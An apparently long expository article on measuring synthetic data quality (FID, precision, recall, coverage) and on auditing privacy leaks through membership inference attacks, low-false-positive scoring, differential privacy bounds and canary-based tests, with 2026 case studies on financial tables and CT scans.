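The experiment also added synthetic images to real ones, whereas a private release has to replace the real images, so its results apply only indirectly to private release. Wu and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, but they suggest that the synthetic images may have too little variety, too few difficult cases, and labels that do not match the images.

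In *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), repainting synthetic photographs in artistic styles made their FID worse. Yet on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, a classifier trained only on synthetic images was most accurate when 80% of them had been repainted, and it nearly matched a classifier trained on the original dataset. Unrealistic colours and textures can be useful for training because they push the classifier to rely on shape.

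### Separating realism from variety

FID combines two failures into one score: images that look wrong, and a collection that leaves out some kinds of real images. Precision and recall measure these failures separately. In the widely used version by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, the evaluator draws a sphere around each real image in feature space, extending to its third to fifth nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of synthetic images that fall inside at least one sphere. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the synthetic images.

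Recall can rise as a synthetic set becomes less varied. Nishankar and colleagues showed this by progressively removing types of image from a synthetic set. The remaining images were farther apart, so the spheres around them grew and took in more real images. Coverage avoids this problem by drawing the spheres around the real images and counting how many contain a synthetic one. In the same test, coverage fell steadily.

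In *Metrics That Matter*, a survey of measures for tabular data, Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues show why two numbers are useful. They built artificial datasets that were equally far from the real one on a standard statistical distance. One lacked a cluster of records found in the real data, and another had an extra cluster. Coverage was 0.78 for the first and 0.93 for the second.

Nishankar and colleagues similarly found that their diffusion model's images were close to the real MRI scans on the study's distance measure but covered only 38% of those scans.

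Precision, recall and coverage do not detect copying. A copy of the training set scores perfectly on all three because its images are identical to the real ones.

### Rewarding new images

Feature Likelihood Divergence (FLD), which Jiralerspong and colleagues proposed in 2023, is one of the few quality scores that penalise copying. It places a small bell curve on each synthetic image in feature space and sets the curves' widths to fit the training images as well as possible. A synthetic image that duplicates a training image gets a very narrow curve, because a narrow curve at that point fits the training image almost perfectly. FLD then measures how well the curves fit held-out real images. Narrow curves fit almost none of them, so a generator that copies gets a worse score.

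In the study by Wu and colleagues, FLD had the strongest correlation in the right direction for both diffusion models, at 0.43 and 0.33, but neither correlation was statistically significant. For the GAN, its correlation was as far in the wrong direction as FID's. FLD is also an average over the whole collection, so if a generator copied ten patients out of 10,000, the score would hardly change, although those ten patients would be fully exposed.

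Nishankar and colleagues report memorisation as a separate number. They count a synthetic image as a likely near-duplicate if it lies closer to a real image than the median distance between a real image and its nearest real neighbour. That threshold is too generous because, by definition, about half of all real images are that close to another real image, so a set of new scans from new patients would score around 50%. The 95% cut-off that Dar and colleagues used for their MRI and X-ray copies is easier to interpret because it keeps chance matches near 5%.

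### Changing the features

The most popular fix is to replace Inception with a better network, but recent results conflict. Yang and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance in six feature spaces and divided each by the distance for real validation images, so a score of 1 means the generated images are as close as new real photographs. Their best generator averaged 1.89 across the six spaces, well short of real images, even though its FID was better than that of the real images. They also found that training a generator against newer feature networks gave better-looking images but a worse FID.

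For medical images, specialised features have not reliably made the scores agree with accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried seven scores, including a Fréchet distance based on RETFound, a network trained on retinal images. The scores mostly ranked the generators the same way, and the retinal one was as wrong about the GAN as the rest. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.64 in the wrong direction.

*Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) compared five feature networks and favoured those suited to the type of scan, but it used the distance to train the generator rather than to judge it. The Fréchet Radiomic Distance, by Konz and colleagues, uses standard radiology measurements of intensity and texture instead of neural networks. Nishankar and colleagues report that it beat FID on several tests, was stable with few images and agreed with radiologists' ratings.

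A domain-specific FID, like the one a 2026 medical imaging contest used, is therefore worth reporting next to the ordinary one. Choosing it because it sounds more appropriate is risky, given how the radiology features performed in the study by Woodland and colleagues. The domain-specific FID should first pass a test on images with relevant damage, such as scans with altered lesions.

### What FID is still good for

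FID takes little compute, needs no labels, and reliably detects damage that affects whole images. It is therefore useful for spotting a failed generator or tracking one generator through training. It can also detect problems that downstream accuracy misses. Ravuri and Vinyals describe a generator that produces perfect images part of the time and pure noise the rest. A classifier trained on this output can learn to ignore the noise and score as well as one trained on real data. FID would detect the noise, which would matter to anyone using the images for another purpose.

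*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025) reports both FID and accuracy because FID reflects how close the real and synthetic collections are overall, while accuracy depends heavily on outliers and on images near the boundary between classes.

Two FID scores are comparable only if they use the same feature network, reference images and number of images. The most informative baseline to report with an FID is the score of a second set of real images, taken from other patients and equal in size to the synthetic set. On the plankton images, an FID of 12 on 3,000 generated images would be almost as good as the score of real data, but the same FID would be poor on ImageNet, where real photographs score 1.68.

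## How does a membership attack on released data work, and how is it scored?

Downstream accuracy and FID measure the quality of a release as a whole. To find out what it reveals about individual people, evaluators attack it themselves, already knowing whose records were used to produce it.

### The membership game

Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, set out the game for synthetic tables. One player, the challenger, stands in for the organisation, and the other is the attacker. They choose a target record and play as follows:

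1. The challenger draws a dataset from the population, without the target and one record short of full size.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin. On heads, the target fills the empty place. On tails, another randomly chosen record does.
3. The challenger trains the generator on the completed dataset and produces a synthetic set.
4. The attacker gets the synthetic set and the target record, and guesses whether the target was in the training data.
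5. They repeat the game many times and count the correct guesses.

An attacker who ignored the synthetic set would be right half the time. If an attacker is right more often than chance can explain, the release carries information about the target.

This version follows one person through many trained generators. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant for classifiers, in which the challenger trains the model first and then flips a coin to decide whether the attacker gets a record from the training set or a new one. Evaluators often train one model and test the attack on thousands of members and non-members. This takes far less computation, but it averages the result over people, which can hide a few who are badly exposed.

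Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, use both versions. For older generators of tabular data, they picked 100 unusual records per dataset and tested each one on 1,000 newly trained generators, half of which had that record in their training data. Diffusion models take too much compute to train that many times, so they tested each of ten models on 200 members and 200 non-members.

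The target can also be a person with several records. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Finding Connections*, built an example in which a customer's membership could be inferred only from their number of transactions. Attacks on single rows did no better than guessing, while an attack that used all of a customer's linked rows was almost always right. Similarly, in a CT study with hundreds of slices per patient, an attack on single slices may understate what the release reveals about the patient.

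### What the attacker holds

Chung and colleagues distinguish three assumptions about the attacker's own data:

- **No auxiliary data.** The attacker has only the release and the target record.
- **Similar data.** The attacker also has real records from the same kind of population, none of them from the training set.
- **Known members.** The attacker already knows that certain records were in the training set and certain others were not, and can use them to tune the attack.

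Chung and colleagues test under the last assumption, which is the strictest test of privacy. It overstates what most strangers could do, but an organisation auditing its own release already has the training data and loses nothing by being cautious. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue for assuming that the attacker has at least similar data. A publisher cannot stop an attacker from getting comparable records elsewhere, such as scans from another hospital.

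Attackers also differ in what they know about the generator. In *TAPAS*, a toolbox of attacks on synthetic tables, Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022) call an attacker who knows nothing about the generator "no-box". A "black-box" attacker knows the training method and can run it on other datasets, and a "white-box" attacker also has the trained parameters. Ward and colleagues doubt that attacks needing access to the generator are very relevant to data releases, because publishers rarely give it out. But a black-box attacker needs only the training method, and a hospital that describes its method in a paper has already published much of it. Houssiau and colleagues treat black-box knowledge as the usual assumption because good security practice does not rely on keeping the method secret.

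### Attacks on synthetic records

Every attack uses the released data to compute one score for the target and flags the target as a member if the score passes a threshold. The attacks differ in what the score measures.

The simplest attack measures the distance from the target to its nearest synthetic record and treats a small distance as a sign of membership. Van Breugel and colleagues describe a version called GAN-Leaks, and a related attack that counts how many synthetic records fall within a set distance of the target. Both need only the synthetic set. The choice of distance measure matters a great deal for images, because two scans of the same chest can differ in almost every pixel.

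The weakness of these attacks is that a typical record has close synthetic neighbours whether or not it was in the training data. Houssiau and colleagues point out that even an exact match proves little unless it is more likely when the record was in that data. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how often matches arise without membership. They randomly held back some real records, generated synthetic text from the rest, and searched that text for identifying details such as names and phone numbers. In a finance dataset, 271 of the 763 matches were what they call phantoms, which the generator would have produced whether or not the person's data had been used.

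Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, adapt the distance attack for a data owner who knows the members. They estimate how nearest-record distances are distributed among members and among non-members, then convert a target's distance into a probability of membership. Their attack is about 200,000 times faster than attacks that train extra generators. It was right 97.5% of the time on a set of Texas hospital records synthesised by a Bayesian network, which models how each column depends on others, but only 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing, on UK census records synthesised by a GAN.

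DOMIAS, the attack that van Breugel and colleagues propose, corrects for how common a record is:

$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

Here $p_G(x)$ is the density of synthetic records around the target $x$, and $p_R(x)$ is the density of real records there, which the attacker estimates from similar data. A high ratio means synthetic records are denser around the target than real records are, as they would be if the generator had overfitted to the target.

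Suppose four in 1,000 synthetic records lie near a patient with a common profile, and so do four in 1,000 real ones. The ratio of synthetic to real is 1, which gives no sign of membership. If one in 1,000 synthetic records lies near a patient with a rare profile, but only one in 10,000 real records does, the ratio is 10, which suggests membership. An attack that used only the synthetic data would rate the common patient as the more likely member. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that such attacks make people in sparse regions of the data, who may belong to minorities, look safe when they are the most exposed.

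The ratio also does not depend on how the data are expressed. Replacing income with its logarithm multiplies both densities at a point by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. A score based on $p_G$ alone would change.

Estimating densities is difficult for images, which have thousands of pixel values. Chung and colleagues describe a practical alternative, which is to train a classifier to tell synthetic images from real non-members. If the classifier labels a real image as synthetic, the image may well have been a member.

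### Shadow models and counting queries

Another approach is to learn directly how a target's presence changes the output, by training many copies of the generator with and without the target. These copies are called shadow models. The strongest attack of this kind on older tabular generators is the one in TAPAS, as extended by Meeus and colleagues:

1. The attacker draws many datasets from similar data and puts the target in half of them.
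2. They train a shadow generator on each dataset and produce a synthetic set from it.
3. In each synthetic set, they count the records that match the target on various subsets of columns.
4. They train a classifier to tell from these counts whether the target was in the training data.
5. They compute the same counts on the real release and apply the classifier.

For a subset $S$ of the columns, the count is the share of synthetic records $z$ in the release $D$ that agree with the target $x$ on every column in $S$:

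$$Q_S(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{z \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[z_s = x_s \text{ for all } s \in S\right]$$

If the target is a widowed farmer aged 83, one query might count widowed 83-year-olds and another might count 83-year-old farmers. Even if the generator never produces a full copy of the farmer's record, several of these counts can be slightly higher when that record was in the training data, and the classifier learns which ones.

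The attack needs only the synthetic set, similar data and the method used to train the generator, but it is slow. Meeus and colleagues took 1.5 to 6 hours per target, so testing every person in a dataset of 1,000 could take 250 days. Counting exact matches suits columns with a few fixed values but would not work on pixels.

Knowing the generation method can also save the attacker work. *TAMIS* (2025) describes MAMA-MIA, an attack inspired by DOMIAS that replaces general density estimates with the specific statistics the generator likely computed from its training data.

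### Attacks on a released classifier

If the organisation publishes a classifier, the attacker can calculate its loss on the target. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, so it is low when the classifier is confident and right. Training lowers the loss on members, so a low loss suggests membership.

Carlini and colleagues tested a loss-based attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using equal numbers of members and non-members. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, slightly worse than guessing. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. Easy images get a low loss whether or not the classifier trained on them, so the attack could identify non-members but not members.

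Their own attack, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), compares the target with itself. The attacker trains shadow classifiers, half with the target and half without, and records the probability $p$ that each gives to the target's correct label. Rescaling it as $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ makes the values roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker then fits one normal curve to the shadow models trained with the target and another to those trained without it, and compares the heights of the two curves at the value $\phi_{\text{obs}}$ from the released classifier:

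$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}};\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Suppose the released classifier gives a difficult skin image a probability of 99.6%, or $\phi_{\text{obs}} = 5.5$. If the shadow models trained on the image average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and those trained without it average 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5, then $\Lambda$ is about 5.3, meaning the observed confidence is over five times as likely if the image was a member. For an easy image with the same 99.6%, the two averages might be 5.6 and 5.4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then $\Lambda = 1$, and the confidence is no evidence either way. The loss attack would score the two images identically.

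Carlini and colleagues used 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10, each of which took about six minutes to train, so the attack takes about a day on one machine. Attacking a classifier trained on synthetic data takes much more computation, because each shadow model requires a new generator, a new synthetic set and a new classifier. Offline LiRA, a version that needs less computation, uses only shadow models trained without the target. It flags the target as a member if the released classifier is unusually confident on it compared with those models.

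The same idea works on a released diffusion model if the attacker uses the model's denoising error in place of the classifier's loss. Yao and colleagues used 20 shadow training sets to run this kind of attack on tabular diffusion models.

| Attack | What it measures | Release it needs | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest record | Distance from the target to the closest synthetic record | Synthetic set | Nothing, though similar data help to set the threshold |
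| DOMIAS | Density of synthetic records around the target, relative to real ones | Synthetic set | Similar data |
| TAPAS and its extension | Counts of synthetic records that partly match the target | Synthetic set | Similar data, the generator's recipe, heavy computing |
| Loss | The classifier's error on the target | Classifier | The target's label |
| LiRA | Likelihood of the classifier's confidence with and without the target | Classifier | Similar data, the training recipe, heavy computing |

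An attacker who has the generator can also draw a synthetic set from it and use the attacks in the first three rows.

### One attack, five scores

Suppose an evaluator tests an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and the attack flags 30 members and 10 non-members. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 3% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 1%.

| Score | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all 2,000 guesses that are right | (30 + 990) / 2,000 = 51% |
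| Advantage | Twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50%, which equals TPR minus FPR | 2% |
| AUC | Chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member | 0.51 |
| TPR at low FPR | Share of members flagged at a fixed, small FPR | 3% at 1% FPR |
| Precision | Share of flagged people who are members | 30 / 40 = 75% |

The AUC depends on how the attack ranks the people it does not flag. It is 0.51 if the attack ranks people in random order within the 40 it flags and within the rest.

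The last two scores show that the attack can pick out a small group of people and be right about three in four of them, although the first three make it look harmless and barely better than a coin toss. A different attack that flags 510 members and 490 non-members also has 51% accuracy, a 2% advantage and an AUC of about 0.51, but only 51% of the people it flags are members, so being flagged is almost no evidence of membership.

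Some papers report the F1 score, which combines precision and TPR. It is a poor choice here because flagging everybody gets an F1 of 0.67, while the attack in the example gets 0.06. On UK census data, Pathak and colleagues' attack had an F1 of 0.63 and an accuracy of 50.1% against a diffusion model, compared with an F1 of 0.27 and an accuracy of 57.9% against a differentially private GAN. F1 makes the diffusion model look far leakier, although the attack on it was no better than guessing.

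### Why scoring at low false positive rates became standard

Early papers mostly reported accuracy or AUC. Carlini and colleagues objected that both are averages, while an attack breaches privacy if it confidently identifies even a few people. More than half of the AUC comes from false positive rates above 50%, which no real attacker would accept. They recommended reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full curve of true against false positive rates on logarithmic axes.

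They then re-ran earlier attacks on well-trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. The loss attack was 59.4% accurate but found no members at 0.1% FPR. An attack by Long and colleagues, which targets only outliers, had the lowest accuracy, 53.5%, but found 2.2% of members at that FPR, more than any other earlier attack. LiRA found 8.4%. Choosing attacks by accuracy had therefore favoured some that could not identify members at a low FPR.

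Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, note that researchers have since widely adopted TPR at low FPR. Papers on synthetic data are less consistent in the metrics they use. In 2026, Ward and colleagues reported AUC, Amin and colleagues reported AUC and a lower bound on ε, and Pathak and colleagues reported accuracy, F1 and logarithmic curves.

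Part of the reason is that measuring a low FPR takes many tests on non-members. Yao and colleagues test one record on 500 generators trained without it, so a single false alarm is an FPR of 0.2%. They therefore cannot measure the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, and they report AUC instead. For diffusion models, they report the TPR at an FPR of 0%, but no false alarms among 200 non-members is still compatible with a true FPR of about 1.5%.

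LiRA's own scores can also be too high. Evaluators usually draw every shadow training set from one fixed pool of records, often taking half the pool each time. Jälkö and colleagues point out that these sets overlap, so the shadow models vary less than models trained on fresh data would. This makes the two normal curves too narrow, and members look easier to distinguish than they are. When each set takes half the pool, the measured variance is about half the true variance. If all the variation came from the choice of training data, a true AUC of 0.70 would then appear as 0.77.

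How the classifier is trained makes a larger difference. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the original set-up on CIFAR-10, where LiRA identified 10.3% of members at 0.1% FPR. This fell to 2.7% when the classifier's owner used standard techniques against overfitting, and to 0.5% when the owner also started from a pretrained network. The classifier's accuracy rose at each step, from 93.6% to 97.0%.

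### Base rates

The precision of 75% in the example holds only because half of the people tested were members. An insurer checking its applicants against a disease study would find far fewer. If one candidate in 100 is a member, 100,000 candidates include 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members. At the same TPR and FPR, the attack flags 30 of the members and 990 of the non-members, so only 30 of the 1,020 flagged people, or about 3%, are members. In general, if a share $\pi$ of candidates are members,

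$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

A flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR divided by FPR, which is 3 in the example. This raises a candidate's probability of membership from 1% to about 3%, so the candidate is still probably not a member. To be 75% sure at this base rate, the attacker would need to find the same 3% of members at an FPR of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. This is another reason to measure attacks at very low false positive rates.

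Jebreel and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice by setting the attack's threshold using only shadow models. Earlier evaluations had set it using the true membership labels of the model under attack, which no outsider has. On CIFAR-10, with the techniques against overfitting in place, a threshold meant to give an FPR of 0.001% gave 0.033% on average. Precision was 91% when 10% of candidates were members and 67% when 1% were, and it varied widely between models. They conclude that LiRA gives weaker evidence that a named individual is a member than earlier papers implied, although an attacker could still use an uncertain flag to decide whom to investigate further.

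The right base rate depends on the attacker. A former employer who knows that someone was treated at a certain hospital in a certain year might start from even odds, while a stranger with a list of names might start from one in 10,000. Carlini and colleagues preferred TPR and FPR because neither depends on how common members are. A reader who has both can work out the precision for any attacker's base rate.

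### What differential privacy allows an attacker

Differential privacy limits every attack, and the limit takes one step to derive. Let $D$ be the training data with the target and $D'$ the same data without it, and let $S$ be the set of all releases that would lead the attacker to say "member". The TPR is then the probability that the release falls in $S$ when the generator trained on $D$, and the FPR is the probability that it does when the generator trained on $D'$. Putting these into the definition of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differential privacy gives

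$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

This holds for any attack, including one by someone who knows every other record in the dataset. At ε = 1 and an FPR of 1%, the TPR can be at most about 2.7%, ignoring δ. At ε = 8, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981, so the formula limits the TPR only when the FPR is below about 0.03%. At an FPR of 0.001%, it caps the TPR at about 3%.

The same argument applied to the releases that lead the attacker to say "non-member" gives a second limit, and the two together cap accuracy at $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. This is 73% for ε = 1, so an attack can still do much better than random guessing under a strong guarantee. But the guarantee limits how much a flag can raise the attacker's confidence. Apart from δ, a flag can multiply the odds of membership by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so at ε = 1 a candidate with a 1% chance of being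 a member can rise to only 2.7%.

Evaluators need to match the attack game to the privacy guarantee. The limit above compares training with the target record to training without it. The game of Meeus and colleagues replaces the target with another record, which amounts to one removal and one addition. Under the add-or-remove definition, the exponent in the limit is then $2\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

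### From an attack to a lower bound on ε

Turned round, the inequality converts an attack's results into a statement about the generator:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\left(\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}\right)$$

If an attack really achieves a TPR of 3% at an FPR of 1%, then ε is at least $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, even if the generator's documentation lists a smaller value. Houssiau and colleagues call the value for the best possible attack the effective ε. Any particular attack gives only a lower bound on it, so a small value may mean that the attack was weak.

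The measured rates are estimates, however, and small counts can produce absurd results. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) gives the example of an attack that flags one member and no non-members. The FPR is zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε if the TPR exceeds δ. If two more trials added one false positive and one false negative, the bound would fall to zero.

The remedy is to replace each measured rate with the least favourable value that the data reasonably allow, using the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives an exact confidence interval for a proportion. Suppose the example's 2,000 trials were independent runs of the game, half with the target and half without. Then, with 95% joint confidence, the TPR is at least 2.03% and the FPR is at most 1.83%. The bound falls from 1.1 with the raw rates to $\ln(2.03/1.83)$, or about 0.1. With ten times as many trials and the same measured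 rates, it would be about 0.8.

The number of trials also limits what an audit can prove. Even a perfect attack, which flags all 1,000 members and clears all 1,000 non-members, would be consistent with a true FPR of 0.37%, so it could not show that ε is above 5.6. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a bound with high confidence often takes thousands or millions of observations. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) used 980,000 models, trained on a problem designed to make membership as easy as possible to infer, to get bounds with 99.9% confidence. A hospital could not train a full-size image generator that many times.

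If an evaluator tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the highest ratio of TPR to FPR, that ratio is partly due to chance. TAPAS avoids this by choosing the attack and the threshold on 10% of the test runs and computing the bound on the other 90%. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) chooses a set of thresholds on separate runs, then widens the confidence intervals to account for testing all of them.

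Amin and colleagues get a lower bound from a single synthetic release, without training any extra generators. They compare how often details unique to people in the training data appear in the release with how often details of held-back people do. The comparison accounts for matches not being independent, since one person's record can supply several. The method takes little enough computation to run before every release, but it can detect only the kinds of disclosure the auditor has specified.

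## When does a reassuring privacy number show little?

Before publishing a synthetic dataset, an organisation hopes to see an attack accuracy near 50% or a lower bound on ε near zero. A release that protects everyone would produce such a result, but so would an attack that was too weak, or one whose few successes were hidden by averaging over thousands of people. Many organisations run no attack and instead measure how close the synthetic records lie to the real ones, which takes almost no effort but misses much of the privacy risk.

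### An average can hide one exposed person

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that even the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR) is an average over everyone tested. They illustrate this with a deliberately absurd mechanism called "name and shame", which checks whether one fixed person is in the training set and publishes 1 if so and 0 if not.

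Suppose an evaluator tests this mechanism on a dataset $D$, a random half of which are members. The attacker knows the named person's status for certain and can only guess about everyone else. Certainty about one record in $|D|$ widens the average gap between the two rates by just $1/|D|$, so for any attack

$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}.$$

With 50,000 records, an attack at an FPR of 0.1% has a TPR of at most 0.102%, which looks like near-perfect privacy. For the named person alone, the TPR is 100% at an FPR of zero. Adding more people to the dataset improves the score further without protecting that person. Differential privacy reflects this leak. Adding the named person always changes the output from 0 to 1, so the definition holds only with δ = 1, as it did for the exact copy of a training set.

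Ordinary models have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how well LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, worked on each image. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members across the whole dataset, but it detected the most exposed image in 99.9% of the models trained on it. The most exposed images included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car and a boat on land. A classifier cannot label these correctly from general patterns, so it has to memorise them.

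### Testing canaries instead of everyone

No hospital can train 20,000 generators. The protocol that Aerni and colleagues propose needs far fewer models because it plants canaries, which are records designed to be as exposed as the worst-placed real ones:

1. Replace 500 training records with canaries. For an ordinary classifier, images with a randomly chosen wrong label work well.
2. Train 64 models. Every model gets the other 49,500 records, and each canary goes into a random half of the models.
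3. Attack each model in turn, using the other 63 as shadow models and adapting the attack to the defence.
4. Report the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% over the canaries alone.

This produces 32,000 guesses, of which 16,000 are about canaries that the attacked model was not trained on. A false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1% then means 16 false alarms, which is enough to measure.

The privacy number depends heavily on which images are used as canaries. Five hundred random images would give roughly the dataset-wide 4%. Even the 500 most exposed real images give only 63%, because exposure falls quickly after the first few. The mislabelled canaries come close to the 99.9% of the most exposed image.

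A canary also has to suit the system. A mislabelled image does not test a model that learns without labels, so Aerni and colleagues used out-of-place photographs from ImageNet for such models. By the same reasoning, a generator trained on unlabelled scans would probably need canaries with unusual anatomy. The canaries must also differ from each other, since a model trained on hundreds of images of boats on land will learn that boats can be on land. Aerni and colleagues consider the general problem of finding strong canaries unsolved.

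Planted mistakes can reflect a risk that real people face, since large datasets usually contain some wrong labels and the image at 99.9% was a real member of CIFAR-10. The canary figure measures the risk to the person most at risk and shows little about the typical person, so an evaluator who wants to know about both needs a figure for each.

### Five defences that looked private

Aerni and colleagues applied the protocol to five classifier training methods that are meant to protect privacy, or might be expected to, but have no formal guarantee. They tuned each to at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The canary scores were from two to more than fifty times the dataset-wide scores, and Aerni and colleagues summarise the dataset-wide scores as understating the risk about tenfold.

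Only one of the five, data-free knowledge distillation, involves synthetic data. The data owner trains a "teacher" classifier on the private images, then trains a generator to produce images that match statistics stored inside the teacher. A "student" classifier learns from those synthetic images and the teacher's predictions on them, and the owner releases the student. Some earlier papers compared the synthetic images with the originals by eye to argue that this method was private.

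The student looked like the most private of the five on the dataset-wide test, but on the mislabelled canaries LiRA found 72.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the second-worst result. The student never saw a private image, so the information presumably reached it through the teacher's predictions, though Aerni and colleagues leave the mechanism to later work. They also failed to build a stronger attack that exploits the generator, but the true exposure may still be higher.

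The other four defences change how a classifier trains on real data, or what it reveals:

- HAMP randomises the confidence that the classifier reports. LiRA found only 2.1% of members across the dataset, but an attack that ignored confidence and checked whether the predicted label survived small shifts and flips of the image found almost three times as many.
- SELENA teaches the final model about each image using only predictions from models that did not train on that image. LiRA found 13.8% of mislabelled canaries, but 52.7% when the training data could also contain a duplicate of the image. The models that had not seen one copy had often seen the other.
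- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling too low. On mislabelled canaries, it did about as badly as HAMP and the distilled student, which leaked between about 30% and 70%.
- Self-supervised learning finds useful features without labels. The attack on its feature network found up to 65% of the out-of-place photographs.

For comparison, Aerni and colleagues trained classifiers using DP-SGD with so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless (ε above 3,000 in one case and above 100 million in the other). The version with 91% accuracy still leaked at least 5.5 times less than the defences of similar accuracy. This makes a low-noise DP-SGD model a sensible baseline for any defence that offers no guarantee. The results don't show that DP-SGD is always better, because the experiments cover one dataset, and the distilled student and SELENA were slightly more accurate, at 92–93%.

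Later work on tabular data supports the emphasis on exposed records. In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) ran a shadow-model attack on seven generators and three datasets, targeting the most isolated record and then a typical one. The attack consistently beat chance in 19 of 21 combinations for the isolated record, but in only 9 for the typical record. For one generator based on random forests, the AUC was 0.63 for the isolated record and 0.51 for the typical one, so whether the generator looked safe depended only on which record was attacked.

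The main qualification is that Jebreel and colleagues found LiRA identifies far fewer members when the owner trains the classifier carefully. But their figures are shares of all members, so they don't measure the risk to the most vulnerable image.

### Financial data: attacks that found nothing

A test that uses a canary can still show little about privacy. In *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation*, Zuo, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested four generators without formal privacy, and differentially private versions of two of them, on six financial tables with data such as loan defaults and credit scores. Their canary was an arbitrary training record with its label changed. They trained ten pairs of shadow generators, with the canary in the training data of one generator in each pair, and taught a classifier to tell from column-by-column counts of the synthetic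 data whether the canary had been included. They then trained one more pair of generators and tested the classifier on 100 synthetic sets drawn from that pair.

The success rates ranged from 41% to 55% and did not track the privacy guarantees. On average across the six datasets, the attack on the private GAN succeeded 50.9% of the time at ε = 1 and 48.8% with no noise.

These results are weak evidence that none of the generators leaks, and Zuo and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. Their classifier most often gave the same answer for every synthetic set, as a classifier that had learned nothing would. They also used only ten shadow pairs, while attacks of this kind on tables commonly use a thousand models or more.

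The results are also more scattered than independent guessing would produce. The accuracy of a thousand independent guesses should be within about 1.6 percentage points of 50% most of the time, but the lowest result, 41.2%, is 8.8 points below. The guesses were probably not independent, because every test set came from the same two generators. Two generators trained separately differ for many reasons besides the canary, and a classifier that picks up one of those other differences will be right on most of the sets or wrong on most of them.

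A stronger attack succeeded on one of the same combinations. Yao and colleagues attacked CTGAN, a GAN for tables, trained on Adult, a sample of US census records, and reached an AUC of 0.94 for one person. However, they trained on 1,000 records and Zuo and colleagues trained on nearly 8,000, and a single record usually affects a model less when the training set is larger. Some of the difference in results may therefore be real protection, but Zuo and colleagues' attack was too weak to show how much. Their paper also warns against treating low success rates as evidence that synthetic data protect people.

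### CT scans: from 0.91 to below chance

In the other 2026 case, the attack at first looked excellent. Andrei, Constantin and colleagues (2026) ran a contest on synthetic lung scans, which they describe in *Overview of the ImageCLEFmedical 2026 GANs task*. For Subtask 1, the teams received 10,000 synthetic CT slices from a GAN and 6,400 labelled real slices, half of which had trained it. They then had to say which of 2,140 further real slices had been in the training data. The organisers scored the answers by Cohen's kappa,

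$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of correct answers and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A κ of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

One team's classifier reached κ = 0.91 in development, but the team's two entries scored −0.04 and −0.08 on the test slices, which correspond to accuracies of 48.1% and 46.1%. Another team had an AUC of 0.76 in its own validation and then scored between −0.03 and −0.08. Every entry, including the organisers' own at −0.006, scored below zero, the κ expected from chance.

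The team trained the classifier that scored 0.91 only on the labelled real slices and never used the synthetic ones, so its later failure does not show whether the GAN leaked information about its training data. The organisers attributed the classifier's development score to overfitting to quirks of that set of slices. They think a change in the type of scan is unlikely, since all the slices came from the same group of tuberculosis patients. If slices from one patient fell on both sides of the team's own split, the network could also have recognised the patient and recalled the label.

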